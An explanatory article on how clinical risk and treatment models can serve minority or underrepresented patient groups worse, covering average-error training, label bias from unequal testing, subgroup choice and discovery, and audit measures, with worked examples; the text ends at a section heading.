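# Detecting whether clinical models serve minority patients worse

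## How clinical models learn from care given mostly to the majority

A clinical model is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into a risk estimate, a dose or a treatment recommendation. Clinical models range from formulas short enough to print on a card to large neural networks. Developers build most of them from records of past patients, so how well a model works for one kind of patient depends on what those records contain about similar patients.

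In most medical datasets, most patients belong to a few well-represented groups. A model trained on such data can do well on average but badly for a group that supplied little of it, and the average alone isn't enough to detect this. Someone who suspects the problem can run a subgroup audit, a planned comparison of the model's errors, recommendations and effects across patient groups.

### Four kinds of model

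The GRACE risk score (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) estimates the chance of death in hospital for patients with non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina that lacks one characteristic sign on the electrocardiogram. Version 2.0 uses eight facts from admission, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score*, explain that an estimate above 3% puts a patient in the high-risk group, while at or below 3% the score does not indicate early invasive treatment.

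Patients need very different doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and too much or too little is dangerous. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) presents a formula, fitted to 4,043 patients, that predicts the dose from clinical facts and genetic variants.

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. Software can learn one from records by reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the patient's condition at a given moment, described by demographics, vital signs and test results. The action is what the clinicians do next. The reward is positive if the patient then improves and negative if not. From many patients' sequences of states and actions, the algorithm works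 out the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, applied this to one decision, whether to add the drug vasopressin in each hour of septic shock for a patient already receiving norepinephrine. They trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, 10% of them Black. The reward combined in-hospital death with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Under the resulting rule, 87% of patients in data from other hospitals would have been started on vasopressin, compared with the 31% whose clinicians started it.

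Language models process free text, and in medicine often images too. They first learn to predict text, and developers then refine them in post-training, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) built one such model, EquiMedGemma-4B, which takes medical images and text. They were concerned that reinforcement learning tends to magnify the biases in data that come mostly from majority patients.

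### What the labels record

A model's label is the recorded outcome or decision that it learns to predict. Labels often record what clinicians did rather than the patient's illness.

The warfarin label is the stable dose each patient eventually reached, which clinicians prescribed and adjusted using a blood test. For a sepsis model, the label may depend on when someone first ordered an antibiotic. The vasopressin policy learned from hours in which a clinician had either started the drug or held off, and no record shows what the other choice would have done for the same patient. Death in hospital is not a clinician's decision, but it also depends on the care that came before it.

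Clinicians' judgement also gets into the inputs. An order for an unplanned lactate test, for example, is informative because a worried doctor placed it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models were given only administrative data and the care team's activity. With no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, those models came close to published benchmarks for models using the full record.

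How much this matters varies by model. Performance is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool, had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. For an updated version, a similar restriction lowered the range only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues do not break these results down by patient group, but if staff suspected sepsis later in some group, they would also place orders later, and a model that relies on those orders would probably flag the same patients late.

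### Who counts as a minority subgroup

A minority subgroup here means a group of patients who supply a small share of the data used to build a model. Ethnicity, age, language, a rare form of a disease or the type of scanner may define the group. Its share of the data can be quite different from its share of the population.

A model can also perform worse for a group that no one has named. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays to examine a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the usual recorded categories, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups found by an algorithm. Many of these groups corresponded to recognizable features of the patient or of how staff had taken the image. An audit by sex and ethnicity alone would have missed the groups with the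 lowest accuracy.

Women are the standard example of a group that gets a worse model despite not being a minority of the population. Developers derived and validated the GRACE 2.0 risk score in mostly male patients. When Wenzl and colleagues tested it on 420,781 patients from the UK and Switzerland, its AUC for death in hospital was 0.86 in men and 0.82 in women. It also underestimated women's risk more than men's, placing some women below the 3% risk threshold who belonged above it.

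Creatinine shows how that can happen. In the UK data, a sex-adjusted estimate indicated worse kidney function in women than in men, even though women's median creatinine was lower (0.9 mg/dL against 1.1), which looks like a sign of healthier kidneys. The same creatinine value indicates different kidney function in women and men, but GRACE 2.0 treats it identically.

### Training to minimise average error

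Developers usually fit a model by making its mean error over all training patients as small as possible, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in it mentions groups, but groups enter through their size. If 90% of patients belong to the majority, then

average error = 0.9 × majority error + 0.1 × minority error.

In this sum, a one-point gain for the majority counts as much as a nine-point gain for the minority. In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review of 108 studies, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that this kind of training can reduce a small group's distinctive risk signals to "statistical noise".

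Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, 900 from the majority and 100 from a minority subgroup. Treatment A succeeds in 70% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients. Treatment B succeeds in 50% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients.

| Rule | Majority successes (of 900) | Minority successes (of 100) | All (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 630 (70%) | 40 (40%) | 670 (67%) |
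| B for everyone | 450 (50%) | 60 (60%) | 510 (51%) |
| A for the majority, B for the minority | 630 (70%) | 60 (60%) | 690 (69%) |

A developer who uses one rule for everyone will choose A, which is correct on average. Separate rules would raise the minority's success rate from 40% to 60% without making anyone else worse off. But the overall rate would rise by only two points, which is easy to overlook or attribute to chance. With these success rates, B would become the better single choice only if the minority made up more than half of all patients.

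Collecting more records in the same proportions, even from a million patients, would only make the choice of A more certain. Nor can a developer find another single rule that is better for everyone. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proof that, once a model minimises the average error over a set of candidates, any candidate with different group errors is worse for at least one group. For example, switching everyone to B would gain the minority 20 points but lose the majority 20. A developer can avoid this trade-off by widening the set of candidates, so that the model can use the patient's group or whatever clinical fact lies behind the difference. Some developers instead change the objective and train for the worst-off group.

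Models that imitate clinicians go wrong in a slightly different way. Suppose that clinicians gave A to 90% of 900 majority patients and 40% of 100 minority patients, or 850 of the 1,000 in total. If the model's inputs leave out the patient's group, all 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, and the model matches clinicians most often by always predicting A. It then agrees with them in 85% of cases overall, but in only 40% of cases among minority patients.

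The two examples can be combined, assuming that within each group the choice of treatment had nothing to do with a patient's chances. The clinicians' mix of treatments then succeeds in 612 majority patients and 52 minority patients, 664 in all, while the model's "A for everyone" succeeds in 670. A hospital comparing only totals would conclude that the model slightly outperforms its doctors. But by averaging over both groups, the model loses something the clinicians were doing right for minority patients, whose success rate drops from 52% to 40%.

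The clinicians might have been wrong, however. If the minority had received B because it was cheaper, and A would have suited them better, disagreement with past practice would be an improvement. Agreement with past decisions is evidence of a good model only to the extent that those decisions were good. The same caveat applies to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer clinicians' goals from their behaviour. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) points out that these methods assume the behaviour was close to optimal, and can recover the wrong goals when it was not.

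### Three causes of a worse model

Sometimes the training data has too few examples of a group. Nadis's *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment* gives the example of a pneumonia dataset with 100 male patients for every female one; a model trained on it would probably detect the disease better in men. The article also reports that an MIT group tested 20 algorithms on a dozen datasets in 2023. Some changes to the models helped with this kind of imbalance, but none helped when the training data contained no patients from the underrepresented group who had the disease.

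In the treatment example, suppose the developer allows separate rules, but the records hold only ten minority patients on each treatment. If B truly works for 60% of minority patients and A for 40%, A will still come out ahead by luck about one time in eight, and the two will tie about as often. Records from enough minority patients would make both results rare.

Training on more patients would not by itself solve the problem when signs relate to outcomes differently across groups. Warfarin is a good example because doctors can sort patients by the two genes that most affect the dose, then compare doses within each class. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* reports that, among patients whose genes predict a normal response, the median stable dose was 40 mg a week for Black patients, 36 for White patients and 28 for Asian patients. Among those whose genes predict sensitivity,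 the medians were 35, 25 and 21. A formula that used only these gene classes would err in a consistent direction for each group, however many patients it learned from. Measurement can create the same problem. Zhao and colleagues cite reviews finding that pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen, may read too high in people with darker skin.

When the best method for a minority group differs from the best method overall, the cause can be hard to identify. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) used an international database of 4,798 patients, of whom 57% were White, 24% Asian and 14% Black. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted doses better than ordinary linear regression for the whole cohort, but linear regression and a closely related method did best for Black patients. The dose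 may follow a simpler pattern in this group, or 665 patients may be too few for a flexible method to improve on linear regression. The second explanation seems more likely, and the difference was tiny anyway, with an average error of 12.17 mg a week for linear regression and 12.33 mg for the method that did best overall.

Models also learn from past treatment decisions that were unequal. In the UK registry that Wenzl and colleagues used, 48.5% of women had coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, against 61.9% of men. Among Swiss patients whom GRACE 2.0 already classed as high-risk, 75.0% of the women and 78.2% of the men had early invasive treatment. Some of these differences may have had good medical reasons. To the extent that they did not, a model that learns to predict who gets angiography will learn to recommend less of it for women, and it will score well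 for doing so. Adding more records or including sex as an input makes the model reproduce this pattern more exactly. Unequal care can also make the recorded outcomes wrong, because a disease that no one tested for is recorded as absent. This is one form of label bias, an error in the labels that differs in size or pattern between groups.

One model can have all of these problems at once. GRACE 2.0 was trained on mostly male data from hospitals that may have treated women less aggressively, and it scores creatinine the same way in both sexes. Wenzl and colleagues responded by training separate models for women and men, and *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* (2025) has since applied that sex-specific version to data on 609,063 patients in ten countries.

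### What "served worse" can mean

People who say that a model serves a group worse may mean that its predictions for the group contain larger errors, that its recommendations suit the group less well, or that the group's patients end up in worse health. One can happen without the others, so auditors have to state which they are testing.

Two standard measures of prediction error are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. For a model that outputs a probability, both depend on the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the model flags a patient. In *Prognostic value of GRACE score for in-hospital and 6 months outcomes*, one cut-off gave a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 53.2% for death in hospital. The score flagged about 94 of every 100 patients who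 died and about 47 of every 100 who survived. A higher cut-off would flag fewer survivors but miss more deaths.

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. A model can be calibrated overall but not within a group. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, and 200 have the event, so it is perfectly calibrated on average. If 162 of those events occur among the 900 majority patients and 38 among the 100 minority patients, the true rates are 18% and 38%. With a threshold of 25%, the model would flag none of the minority patients, even though their true rate is well above the threshold.

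*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) measures this kind of failure as the average difference, within a subgroup, between what happened and what the model predicted. The paper warns that if a subgroup consistently receives an effective treatment, fewer of its members have the event, so the model seems to overestimate their risk even if it was right about what would have happened without treatment. A calibration gap may therefore reflect the care a group received as well as errors in the model.

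Even for plain prediction error, the size of the gap between groups can depend on the measure. With the best overall method in the nine-way warfarin comparison, the average error for Black patients was 12.33 mg a week, twice the 6.10 mg for Asian patients, while the error for White patients was 9.36 mg. The predicted dose fell within 20% of the actual one for 42.2% of Black patients, 46.6% of Asian patients and 46.2% of White patients. The gap is much smaller on this proportional measure because Black patients take larger doses on average, so the same proportional error comes to more milligrams. The proportional measure is probably the better guide, since a change of more than 20% is considered possibly significant for the patient in the study.

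Comparing how often each group receives a recommendation does not show whether the recommendation suits them. A rule that recommends A to everyone treats both groups identically but is still wrong for one of them. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant difference between racial groups in how often their rule recommended vasopressin, but a rule that recommends it to 87% of patients would be expected to show little difference. They also compared the rule's estimated benefit across groups, which is a more relevant check, and again found no significant difference. The three outside datasets included 1,064 Black patients, however, and a comparison with a group of that size could have missed a real difference. The researchers list limited transfer to underrepresented groups among the study's weaknesses.

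Patients care about their health, but worse health is the hardest harm to attribute to a model. In the UK registry, 5.8% of women and 3.9% of men died in hospital. The women were also older, with a median age of 76 against 69, and the excess risk disappeared after Wenzl and colleagues adjusted for such differences. A raw gap in deaths would exist even without risk scores. To attribute a difference in outcomes to a model, researchers have to compare similar patients treated with and without it, as they later did for warfarin formulas in randomised trials.

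## Choosing the subgroups and describing them clinically

Auditors should write down which groups they will compare before they see any of the model's errors. If they compare enough groups, they will find a gap somewhere by chance, and if they choose the groups afterwards, they cannot easily tell that gap from a real one. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest what to test next. They regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory, because a confirmatory one needs enough data on every group and has to account for everything else that affects performance. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep their list of groups short.

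### Reasons to put a group on the list

In practice, subgroups tend to come from whatever demographic columns the dataset has. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, 14% used clinical groups, such as patients with a particular disease, 5% used features of the hospital or scanner, and none used disability. The researchers then asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care who might be harmed by three tools the hospital was considering, and identified 11 more groups.

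In some of these groups, illness looks different or a healthy state looks like illness. One tool checks electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A developer pointed out that T-wave inversion, which would suggest the disease in someone of Northern European ancestry, can be normal in a young Black athlete. Another tool predicts whether a repeat blood test will come back stable, so that doctors can skip it. A clinician worried about patients restarting anticoagulants after a bleed, who need several days of monitoring even if their results look steady.

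Other groups have trouble getting or using care. The third tool predicts hospital readmission within 30 days. Interviewees worried about patients with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions. None of the 73 studies had compared patients by language. One patient asked whether the tool would work for people from outside Stanford, who were scarce in its training data. Any hospital adopting a model built elsewhere should ask whether it will work for its own patients.

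These are mostly informed guesses about where to look. A developer reported that earlier versions of the readmission tool performed worse for patients with diabetes or mental illness, but the interviews were not a test of the tools.

### Broad categories

A group can be on the list and still be too broad. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and Asian people and Pacific Islanders together supplied less than 3% of the data behind them. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* *Groups*, tested the equations on 542,848 members of a Californian health system. They divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so a figure above 1 means that the equations overestimate risk. These are some of their results for the simpler version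 of the equations:

| Group | Patients | Predicted ÷ observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 1.18 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 |
| Southeast Asian, except Vietnamese | 5,197 | 1.04 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 |

The figure of 1.18 is too low for Korean patients and too high for Filipino patients. Researchers often also combine Asian people and Pacific Islanders into one category. Here that category would be 93% Asian, so the equations would appear to overestimate risk for the whole category, even though they underestimate it for Pacific Islanders.

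Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, had already run a similar test on 361,778 patients elsewhere in California. They measured calibration slope, where a value below 1 means the equations overestimated risk. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, 0.73 for Chinese patients and 0.99 for Asian Indian patients. Both studies suggest that the equations overestimate risk for Chinese patients and are roughly accurate for Indian or South Asian patients. The results differ for Filipino patients, whose slope was 0.77 in Yan and colleagues' study. That study counted outpatient diagnoses as well as hospital ones, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because it should have raised observed rates and made overestimation look smaller. A hospital shouldn't assume that another hospital's result for a subgroup applies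 to its own patients.

Splitting a broad category leaves fewer patients in each group, so the estimate for 5,843 Korean patients is much less certain than the one for all Asian patients. A sensible compromise is to report the broad category along with the narrowest groups that have a clinical rationale and enough patients. Developers face the same choice when they train a model. *From prediction to practice* compares two versions of a chemotherapy model, one trained with individual ethnicities and the other with wider groups. Their overall performance was almost identical, but the version trained with individual ethnicities did better for women and for Indian and Pakistani patients, while the other did better for men and older patients.

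### Recorded, reported and missing identity

The ethnicity in a medical record may come from the patient or from a receptionist's guess. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* describes a survey of 4,333 parents in three American health systems. In one system, the record had the wrong race for up to one child in five.

Errors in recorded ethnicity are concentrated in small groups. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared English health records with the 2021 census. Agreement was at least 96% for White British people and at most 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller people. Two of the four health datasets had no Gypsy or Irish Traveller category, so an audit based on either could not include the group.

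Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, similarly compared health records with census data for 5.86 million American primary care patients. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients, with rates from 17.7% for White patients to 39.1% for Pacific Islanders. Where both sources had an entry, 8.0% of entries disagreed. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common in Pacific Islanders than in White patients when patients were grouped by their health records, and 5.5 points more common when they were grouped by census data.

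Census entries aren't fully reliable either. One person usually fills in the census for the whole household, and 5.1% of people had different entries in two census surveys taken within a few years of each other. Ouyang and colleagues do not call either source correct.

How an auditor should record a group depends on why the group is being checked. Barocas and colleagues separate social categories, such as race, from observable properties, such as skin tone. If the concern is that a fingertip oximeter gives inaccurate readings on dark skin, the auditor should record skin tone, since race is only a rough substitute. The identity that staff perceived could matter more than the patient's self-reported identity if the concern is that staff take some patients' pain less seriously. For most other purposes, self-report is the better choice.

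Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity should stay in the audit as a separate group. In the study by Yan and colleagues, 22,386 patients had unknown race or ethnicity. The calibration slope for this group was 0.71, further from 1 than that of any broad racial or ethnic group, so excluding these patients would have removed the worst result.

### Combined groups

A model can perform well on average for women and for Black patients but still perform poorly for Black women. Auditors therefore often combine characteristics, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands make 48 groups.

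*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The gap in sensitivity was 1.8 percentage points between Black and White patients and 3.2 points between women and men. Across the four combinations of race and gender, the largest gap was 9.4 points. The largest difference among four small groups will usually exceed the difference between two big ones, even if group membership has no effect, so the researchers compared the observed disparities with those expected if membership were random. They found them similar. The result supports making this check, but it is only weak evidence that the model serves any of the four groups worse.

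Combined groups can still matter. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) breaks down a chest X-ray model's missed diagnoses by sex, age, race and their combinations. It reports that the model's disparities were larger than radiologists' on all three conditions compared. But each combination should have its own reason to be on the list, as young Black athletes did for the electrocardiogram tool.

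### The characterisation table

The next step is to describe each subgroup's illness, presentation, tests, treatments and outcomes before anyone scores the model. This clinical characterisation mainly helps identify which comparisons will be hard to interpret.

In the invented example below, a model predicts whether emergency patients with a suspected heart attack will have one confirmed within 30 days, and the minority subgroup is patients who need an interpreter. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases over several hours, so doctors often test for it twice.

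| Row | No interpreter | Interpreter needed | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9,400 patients, 752 heart attacks | 600 patients, 30 heart attacks | Too few events to measure sensitivity well |
| Median age | 58 | 66 | Age may explain a gap in performance |
| Severity: low blood pressure on arrival | 4% | 7% | Patients arrive later or sicker |
| Symptoms: chest pain recorded | 81% | 62% | The model may rely on a sign this group lacks |
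| Other illnesses: diabetes | 18% | 31% | Risk factors differ |
| Tests: second troponin test | 74% | 55% | Staff may be missing diagnoses |
| Missing values: no time of onset | 6% | 24% | The model has less to work with |
| Treatments: antiplatelet drugs | 46% | 35% | Care differs, or the illness does |
| Outcomes: heart attack recorded | 8% | 5% | Lower risk, or missed cases |
| Follow-up: status known at 30 days | 95% | 78% | Some outcomes are unknown |

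The size row should count events as well as patients. Sensitivity in the interpreter group will be calculated from 30 heart attacks, so each one the model misses lowers sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

Age, severity and other illnesses make up a group's case mix, which can vary a lot even within a broad category. In Yan and colleagues' data, the average Asian Indian patient was 43 and the average Japanese patient was 56. Ranking patients is often harder for a model when they are all old and ill than when some are healthy and some are sick, so a difference in case mix could produce a performance gap even if the model has no fault specific to the group. Diagnoses of other illnesses also depend on whether anyone looked for them, so a low rate of recorded diabetes may simply mean little testing.

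Interpreting differences in symptoms takes some clinical judgement. Chest pain might be recorded less often in the interpreter group because its members are older, or because it didn't come up in a hurried conversation without an interpreter. The model receives the same input in both cases, but the remedies differ.

Testing and missing values are closely linked. Au and colleagues found that 72% of Filipino and 85% of Vietnamese patients had no result for a urine protein test that the fuller version of PREVENT can use. The rows also need to cover patients the auditor excluded. Yan and colleagues dropped 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible patients (45%) because a key measurement was missing. If exclusions fall more heavily on one group, an audit of the remaining patients could miss the people the model serves worst. Filling the gaps with a default value is risky too. Au and colleagues counted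 the roughly 30% of patients with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers. This was reasonable because most people in their data had never smoked, but the same choice would underestimate risk in a group with many unrecorded smokers.

An auditor can't tell from the table whether a difference in treatment is good medicine or unequal care. The difference does show that treatment may have changed the outcomes the model is supposed to predict.

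Patients needing an interpreter are older, sicker on arrival and more often diabetic, yet the outcome row shows fewer recorded heart attacks among them. Loss to follow-up explains only part of this. If all the recorded heart attacks were in patients whose status is known, the rates among those patients are 6.4% for the interpreter group and 8.4% for the comparison group. Another 18 heart attacks would bring the interpreter group up to 8%, and 270 of its members never had a second troponin test. Before scoring the model, the auditor should find out whether the missing cases are among those 270.

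Follow-up can differ between groups in length as well as completeness. Yan and colleagues followed patients of unknown race for an average of 6.6 years and White patients for 8.4. Shorter follow-up leaves less time for events to appear in the record, which might account for some of the apparent overestimation in the unknown group.

Publishing such a table would also help other people who use the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, which call for open reporting of a dataset's limitations and biases. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in the voting that shaped the recommendations.

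### Finding groups with an algorithm

Algorithmic subgroup discovery tries to find groups from the data, so the auditor doesn't have to name them first. A neural network turns each image or patient record into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that similar cases have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar representations. The auditor measures the clinical model's performance in each group and looks for recorded characteristics that are unusually common there.

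Bissoto and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They used 178,684 images to train the model, 22,263 to form the clusters and 22,281 for testing. They clustered the images using the model's predictions and representations from CLIP, a general-purpose network not trained specifically on medical images, whereas some auditors use the audited model's own internal representations. The clustering algorithm did not use the correct diagnoses. They set the number of clusters at 15 and compared these with 17 groups defined by recorded data such as sex, age, race, other findings and the angle of the X-ray.

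| Measure | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy among discovered groups, but its detailed results include a group at 0.92.

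To profile a group, the researchers compared how common each recorded characteristic was inside and outside it. The strongest associations were with how staff had taken the image: whether from the front or side, whether the beam entered from the front or back, and whether tubes or other devices were in view. Associations with patient characteristics were weaker, though one group had disproportionately many men with a high body mass index, and in that group the model found only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Another group, for which the model's accuracy was 0.76, was associated with pacemakers.

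Some groups were hard to explain. Two had similar profiles, both associated with support devices, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. The two groups may differ in something that no one recorded, although the 0.39 estimate is imprecise.

There is some reason to doubt the headline range of accuracy. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, so the model flagged almost everyone. Those figures imply that about 61% of the group had an enlarged heart, so flagging everyone would be right about 61% of the time. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it could group high-scoring images that had nothing else in common. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each of these patients a 61% risk would have the same accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues describe the scores in this group as inflated, which would be a real fault,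 but showing this requires comparing predicted and observed risk.

Without that group, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, which is barely wider than the range across the recorded groups. That group was also the only one in the study with a statistically significant difference in AUC. Sensitivity still varies widely, but sorting patients partly by their scores tends to widen that range too. The experiment shows that clustering can identify images worth inspecting, but it is less convincing evidence that gaps between hidden groups are much larger than gaps between recorded ones.

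The groups also depend on the choice of network. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical material, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. Four were now linked to lung disease, up from none, and one had a disproportionate share of older patients. The link with body mass index disappeared.

Researchers can also use clustering to describe patients when they have no model to audit. In a review of clustering in healthcare data, Long (2026) argues that it can reveal clinically important differences that standard categories miss. But he warns that clusters in insurance claims and health records may reflect where the data came from. If two hospitals code the same illness differently, their patients could look like two different types.

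### Named groups or discovered ones

Discovered groups are useful mainly because they don't depend on someone having thought of the problem or recorded the relevant fact. A list drawn up from demographic columns would not include "X-rays with pacemakers", for example. Such groups matter even when a model passes the usual checks. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast cancer screening tool that performed evenly by race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain imaging and pathological subgroups. Discovery can also work when identity data are missing or unreliable.

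Clustering can miss a group that people care about. Among the recorded groups in Bissoto and colleagues' study, Black patients had the largest disparity, with a sensitivity of 0.60, against 0.47 overall, and a specificity of 0.89, against 0.94. The model found more of their enlarged hearts but also raised more false alarms. Yet none of the 15 discovered groups was significantly associated with being Black. The only ethnicity significantly associated with a discovered group was Pacific Islander, in the pacemaker group. Clustering groups cases that a network represents similarly, but patients who share a social position need not have similar X-rays, so a small minority may be spread thinly across every cluster.

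Results for named groups are also easier to act on. A hospital can tell patients who need interpreters that a model works less well for them, and it can check the same group again next year. It can do little of this for "cluster 6" until someone works out what the patients in it have in common.

The named groups, fixed in advance, belong in the confirmatory part of an audit, and discovery belongs in the exploratory part. If the model performs poorly on a cluster, clinicians have a reason to look through its cases for something in common. If they find it, they can define the group in words that another hospital could apply, and test the model on new patients who fit the definition.

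## Checking whether past decisions distort the data for some groups

An auditor measures a model's errors by comparing its predictions with reference labels, which usually come from the same records as its training labels. If unequal care made those labels wrong for one group, the predictions of a model that learned the mistake will match them, and the audit will miss the error. Auditors therefore have to check the labels before using them to score a model.

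### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Many labels depend on a test result, and developers commonly label untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers do this because reviewing every patient's chart would cost too much, and a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else. They call any difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and call it "undertesting" when the patients being compared are at the same risk. Equal testing rates can hide undertesting, because if one group is sicker, its members are getting fewer tests than their risk warrants.

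Suppose two groups each have 200 sick patients. Clinicians test 160 in group A and 100 in group B. The test is always right, and the records list untested patients as healthy. A model flags 80% of the recorded cases in both groups but only 20% of the unrecorded ones, because it has learned to recognise the kind of patient clinicians test.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 200 |
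| Tested, so recorded as sick | 160 | 100 |
| Recorded cases that the model flags | 128 | 80 |
| **Measured sensitivity** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Untested, so recorded as healthy | 40 | 100 |
| Unrecorded cases that the model flags | 8 | 20 |
| **True sensitivity** | **68%** (136 of 200) | **50%** (100 of 200) |

The audit finds no gap, but the true gap is 18 percentage points. According to the labels, the model misses 32 patients in group A and 20 in group B, but it actually misses 64 in group A and 100 in group B. Limiting the audit to tested patients would not help, because all the recorded cases come from tested patients. The model also caught 8 unrecorded cases in group A and 20 in group B. The labels turn these into false alarms, so correct detections make group B's results look worse.

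A calibration check can fail in the same way. Suppose the true rate of illness is 20% in both groups, but the recorded rates are 16% in group A and 10% in group B. A model whose predictions averaged the recorded rate in each group would appear calibrated on average, even though it underestimated group B's risk by half.

The 18-point gap is the product of two differences. Clinicians test 80% of sick patients in one group and 50% in the other, a 30-point difference. The model flags tested cases 60 points more often than untested ones (0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18). If either were zero, the gap would disappear.

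Undertesting therefore does not always make a model worse for one group than for another. Chang and colleagues worked out when it does, judging a model by how well it ranks patients by risk. If two groups have the same characteristics, and those characteristics have the same relationship to illness in both, the model cannot distinguish the groups, so any harm from the missing labels affects both equally. This is unlikely in practice, because even when a model is not given group membership, its other inputs usually differ between groups.

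If one group has a higher average risk, it matters which group is undertested. The researchers simulated patients with ten characteristics, who were sick if a score based on those characteristics reached 5. They then raised one group's testing threshold from 5, at which every sick patient is tested, to 7. When they raised it for the higher-risk group, the gap in AUC between the groups grew with the threshold. When they raised it for the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when clinicians missed nearly all of that group's cases. The higher-risk group supplies most of the cases the model learns from, so losing them does more damage.

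The groups may also differ in which signs indicate illness, as women and men do with heart attacks. In the simulations, the performance gap widened as the signs diverged, even when both groups had the same characteristics. The model can still learn the correct order of risk if clinicians miss only the lowest-risk cases in each group. But if clinicians look for the majority's signs in everyone, they may miss minority patients at very high risk, and the model learns to rank those patients low.

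These results assume that the recorded characteristics fully determine who is sick, which is never quite true of real patients. They also concern ranking, and a model can rank patients correctly while underestimating every patient's risk. But the simulations identify a bad combination, in which clinicians undertest a higher-risk group. The problem can sustain itself, because a model trained on the resulting records gives the group low risk estimates, and clinicians who trust those estimates order even fewer tests.

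### Cost recorded in place of need

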